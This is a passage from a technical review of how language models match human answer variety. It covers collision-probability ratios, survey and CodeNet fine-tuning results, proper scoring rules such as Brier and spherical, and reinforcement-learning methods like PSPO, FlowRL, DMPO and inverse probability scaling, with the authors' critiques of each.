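
R = C(p) / C(q), where C(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ².

A ratio of 2 means two of the model's answers match twice as often as two people's answers do, so the model offers half as many effective options. A ratio below 1 means the model is too varied.

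Training on a finite sample can push the ratio either way. Each training run sees different examples and ends at a slightly different p. Let b be the average p minus q. Averaged over runs,

C(p) − C(q) = variance + Σᵢ bᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ qᵢbᵢ.

The last term, which they call alignment, is positive when the model's errors favour answers that are already common in the target. For a 70/30 target, whose collision probability is 0.58, the terms work out as follows:

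| Models after training | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half give 60/40, half give 80/20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| All give 50/50 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| All give 90/10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

The models in the top row have the right probabilities on average, but they still repeat the same answers too often. Noise alone therefore makes models too narrow, and only a bias towards rarer answers can make them too varied.

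Skobelev and colleagues measured these terms in two artificial languages with known probabilities, training 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes per language. Models that started from random weights were too varied with the least data and too narrow at most other sizes. Models that had first learned to favour a few common tokens were too narrow, and with 500 training sequences their outputs collided about 4.5 times as often as the target's. Most of that gap was variance, which comes from each model fitting chance patterns in its own training sample.

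### Surveys and programs

For real data, the same researchers fine-tuned four open models on answers to the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question with listed options. The researchers read the model's probabilities for the options and compared them with the answers of at least 60 people in that group. The table gives the range of median collision ratios across the three surveys:

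| Model | Before tuning | Highest at any training size | After tuning on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 1.92–1.95 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 2.19–2.72 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.18–1.97 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 1.34–2.22 | 0.99–1.02 |

The smaller Qwen model started near 1, got worse with a little tuning, and returned to near 1 with more data. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all twelve medians stayed within 10% of 1. When the researchers compared the fully tuned models only with people whose answers they had kept out of training, the medians were between 1.01 and 1.08.

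A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the probabilities match, because an 80/20 split and a 20/80 split both have a collision probability of 0.68. The untuned Qwen model shows this mismatch in practice. Skobelev and colleagues also measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for the model to match people. Before tuning, the median distance was at least 0.32 for every model and survey, including those where the ratio was about 1. After tuning on all the data, it was between 0.06 and 0.11, which is much better evidence that the models had learned how people answer.

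They then repeated this with human solutions to programming problems from the CodeNet dataset. Two programs are almost never identical, so they replaced exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1, based on how many edits turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. Before tuning, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human ones, and both Gemma models' were less varied. Tuning moved all four medians closer to 1. But the human programs had all passed the tests, while the models' programs only had to parse, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have been mistakes.

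### Why matching the text also fixes the variety

There is a general reason for these results. For any target q and model p,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(q ‖ p).

The KL divergence here is the model's excess log loss. The proof considers two independent draws at a time. The chances of a match under the model and under the target differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. The divergence for pairs is twice that for a single draw, so the bound is the square root of the single-draw divergence.

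An excess loss of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of at most 0.1 in collision probability. Ordinary supervised training minimises this loss, so with enough representative data the model must also learn the right amount of variety, without the entropy-preserving changes to the fine-tuning loss that other researchers have proposed.

The bound is useful only for short answers. Excess loss adds up over tokens, so a 200-token reply with an excess of 0.01 per token has a total of 2. The bound is then 1.4, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Skobelev and colleagues accept that the bound can't explain their programming results.

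The tuned probabilities reflect how the survey respondents answered, and the researchers counted those respondents without the weights that pollsters use to represent a whole population. The probabilities don't estimate whether an answer is true. If ordinary preference training follows, its objective has a different optimum, so a gap between the model's probabilities and the survey answers can return however much data there is.

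### Other proper scores for text

Supervised training doesn't have to use the log score. Besides the token-by-token Brier score, Shao and colleagues tested the *spherical score*,

S(p, i) = pᵢ / √(Σⱼ pⱼ²).

Its expected value is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the reported and true distributions, so it too is highest when the two match.

Among the models Shao and colleagues trained from scratch, those trained with the log score learned fastest and ended up best, and those trained with the Brier score came last. They suspect the Brier score did poorly because its early gradients are weak and because they used settings that other researchers had tuned for the log score. A simple calculation supports the first explanation. If a new model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, the gradient that raises the correct token's raw score has a size of about 1 with the log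 score and 0.00004 with the Brier score.

Switching scores later worked better. The figures below are BLEU scores, with averages over four translation directions for the LLaMA models:

| Model | Log score | Brier score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, English–German | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Large model, English–French | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |

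The small and large translation models were trained first on the log score and then on the new scores. The LLaMA models used the new scores only for instruction tuning.

These gains come from beam search, so they are weak evidence about whether the model's probabilities are honest. Shao and colleagues also found, on English–German test text, that fine-tuning with the Brier or spherical score raised both of those scores but substantially lowered the log score. All three scores have the same optimum, but a real model never reaches it, and short of the optimum the scores weight errors differently. If training cuts the probability of the actual next token from one in a thousand to one in a million, the log score falls by 6.9 and the Brier score by only about 0.002. A trainer who wants unusual continuations to keep some probability therefore has good reason to stay with the log score.

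The same insensitivity caused trouble when they combined the new scores with label smoothing. With 100 possible tokens, one of them certain before smoothing, and ε = 0.1, a model that still gives that token probability 1 has an infinitely bad log score but loses only 0.01 in Brier score and 0.0001 in spherical score. They had to add a log penalty for tokens whose probability fell below the smoothed minimum. On ten small translation tasks, this raised average BLEU for the Brier version from 33.8 to 34.5.

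Later work has used proper scores in several ways. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) trains on slightly altered text and tries the Brier score and its generalisation to other powers. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) uses a squared score in models that generate text through continuous vectors. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scores as reinforcement-learning rewards for stated forecasts.

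### A proper score for sampled answers

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) applies the Brier score to the final answers a model samples. Rearranging the hits-minus-collisions formula shows that the chance of a right answer equals half the Brier score plus half the collision probability. An ordinary correctness reward is therefore a proper score plus a reward for repetition. Fan's method, *Proper Scoring Policy Optimization* (PSPO), removes the repetition reward.

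On a single question with a known answer, the correctness reward and the Brier score are both highest when the model always gives the right answer. They differ only across questions that the model can't tell apart, where the correctness reward favours certainty and the Brier score favours probabilities that match how often each answer is right. So certainty about a memorised answer isn't dishonest, and testing for honest uncertainty requires more than one question.

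Training with GRPO requires two corrections. Fan proves that subtracting the group average puts some of the repetition reward back, with a weight of 1/(G − 1) for groups of G answers. In groups of eight, a model that is 90% confident in an answer would give it about 97% of the time. Multiplying the deviations in the repetition penalty by 7/6 corrects this. GRPO's division by the standard deviation must also be removed, because it makes the objective improper again.

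So far Fan has tested PSPO only in simulations, with five possible answers per problem. In one simulation, the model could not learn to distinguish the exceptional problems from the usual ones. In another, it could learn this, but ten times more slowly than it learned general habits.

| Simulation and training | One sample right | Most frequent answer right | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
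| Nothing to learn, GRPO | 64.4% | 64.4% | 64.5% |
| Nothing to learn, Brier score | 46.6% | 64.3% | 90.3% |
| Slow learning, GRPO | 76.9% | 78.7% | 86.6% |
| Slow learning, Brier score | 72.3% | 82.1% | 97.8% |
| Slow learning, Brier score then correctness | 75.4% | 80.8% | 95.8% |

Honest frequencies made single samples worse, which is unavoidable when a model can't tell questions apart. The 82.1% result is more interesting. GRPO had nearly eliminated the minority answers before the model learned when they were right, so it had no correct samples left to learn from.

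It is unknown whether real language models learn that slowly. Fan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 150 steps. Its accuracy on one attempt at a set of maths problems rose from 38.8% to 51.4%, but a majority vote over 16 attempts became slightly less accurate. This pattern fits the simulations. PSPO's last stage gradually restores the repetition reward to improve single answers, so anyone who wants honest frequencies should stop training before that stage.

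### Reinforcement learning towards a reward-based target

Often a trainer has no sample of good answers, only a reward. Several methods turn the reward into a target distribution. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, use

p*(x) proportional to p₀(x) · exp(b · r(x)),

where p₀ is the reference model and b = 15. For each sampled answer, training penalises the squared difference between the log of its probability and the log of its target. A small extra network learns the constant that makes the target sum to one.

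This target matches the optimum under an ordinary KL penalty of weight 1/15, so any extra variety has to come from how training approaches it. Two adjustments by Zhu and colleagues make the target far more extreme. First, they standardise rewards within each group, so if six of eight answers are right, the target multiplies the probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one by about 10¹⁵. Second, they divide log-probabilities by the answer's length, which raises that factor to the power of the length when the two answers are equally long.

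A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% across six maths benchmarks when trained with FlowRL and 38.3% with GRPO. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6% with FlowRL and 32.5% with GRPO. An AI judge also rated FlowRL's solutions as much more diverse. The GRPO run may have been a weak baseline, since it lowered the larger model's score on one benchmark from 27% to 19%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, compared FlowRL and GRPO on another seven-billion-parameter model and got a different result. FlowRL averaged 40.2% on maths, GRPO 42.5%, and their own method, DMPO, 44.5%. DMPO keeps GRPO's objective and adds a term that works within each group of samples. This term gives each answer a target share of the group proportional to exp(r/α), with α around 1, and penalises the squared gap between that target and the model's share.

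But DMPO calculates the model's "share" from the average log-probability per token instead of the real sampling probability, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If two equally good 100-token answers have averages of −0.5 and −0.6, DMPO gives them shares of 52% and 48%, close to the even split it aims for, although the model is about 22,000 times as likely to produce the first. The paper's claim that perfect matching would make the model sample in proportion to exp(r/α) therefore doesn't hold.

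DMPO also produced better solutions than GRPO to hard optimisation problems such as route planning, reaching 43.9% of a reference solver's quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. This score doesn't measure how many different solutions the model finds, and DMPO's entropy during training was lower than GRPO's.

*Inverse probability scaling*, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, makes a more direct change. Ordinary training reinforces an answer in proportion to its reward times how often the model gives it, so common answers get more reinforcement. The method divides each reward by the answer's current probability, which it treats as a fixed number. The average push on answer i's raw score is then

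r(i) − p(i) · Σₖ r(k),

which is zero when p(i) is the answer's share of the total reward. Rewards of 3 and 1 lead to frequencies of 75% and 25%, and equal rewards lead to equal frequencies.

In one small test, 35 paths through a grid led to one prize and 7 paths led to an equally good one. GRPO ended up almost always at the first prize, while the scaled version kept visiting both about equally. The main test used puzzles with many valid answers and measured the share of them that each trained model found:

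| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D shapes that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit the observations | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

In a search for drug-like molecules, the method found 7,371 distinct high-scoring ones, against 5,695 for an established algorithm.

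In practice, the trainer has to estimate each answer's probability from its frequency in the group and set a floor on that estimate to prevent huge multipliers. The best causal-graph result came from groups of 16 with a floor of 0.2. At those settings, an answer that appears once gets the same multiplier as one that appears three times, and the method mostly stops any single answer from taking more than a fifth of the samples. Performance was also erratic, and groups of 32 found only 25.6% of the graphs.

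### When is a reward-proportional frequency a belief?

If a model gives answers in proportion to their rewards, its frequencies are beliefs only if the rewards are themselves probabilities. Inverse probability scaling can meet this condition. Suppose each question has exactly one right answer y, and the reward is 1 for y and 0 for anything else. The average update is

Σₐ p(a) · (1[a = y] / p(a)) · ∇log p(a) = ∇log p(y),

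which is the gradient of the log score. Over questions the model can't tell apart, an answer's average reward is its chance of being right, and the frequencies settle at exactly those chances.

The published version loses this property because it runs inside GRPO. If two of eight samples are right, scaling raises their rewards from 1 to 4. GRPO then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones, with or without the scaling. On questions with a single right answer, the method is therefore identical to plain GRPO, and a trainer who wants honest frequencies has to leave out the division by the standard deviation.

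Small groups cause a further error. Fan analyses MaxRL, another method that approximates the log score from groups of samples. If the true chances of five answers are 65%, 20%, 8%, 5% and 2%, training with groups of eight gives the top two about 81% and 19%, and the rest almost nothing. Groups of 64 bring the probabilities close to the true chances, but the rarest answer still gets under 1%.

When several answers are right, how often a model gives each one no longer measures how likely that answer is to be right. If there are three valid causal graphs, the model should give each a third of the time, even if all three are certain to be valid. With two candidates that are equally likely to be valid, it gives each half the time whether that likelihood is 90% or 10%, because each answer's frequency is its average reward divided by the total. A user therefore can't tell from the frequencies how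 likely either answer is to be valid.

This can also happen when there is a single right answer, if the model never produces it. If one candidate has a 30% chance of being right, another has a 10% chance, and there is a 60% chance that the answer is something else, the model ends up giving the first candidate 75% of the time and the second 25%.

Graded rewards are even further from probabilities. A molecule that scores 0.85 and one that scores 0.80 would appear in a ratio of about 52 to 48, but those aren't their chances of working as drugs. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to rewards of 3 and 1 changes the split from 75/25 to 67/33, although the difference between the rewards stays the same. Exponential targets like FlowRL's don't depend on where the scale starts, but they distort beliefs in the same way as an entropy bonus on a correctness reward. With b = 15,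 a neutral reference and plain 0/1 rewards, a belief of 60% would become a frequency of 95%.

Preference matching is a better example of training for the right spread of answers, because the exponentials of its rewards estimate the share of raters who prefer each answer. However, the frequencies of the model's answers accurately reflect only what raters prefer.
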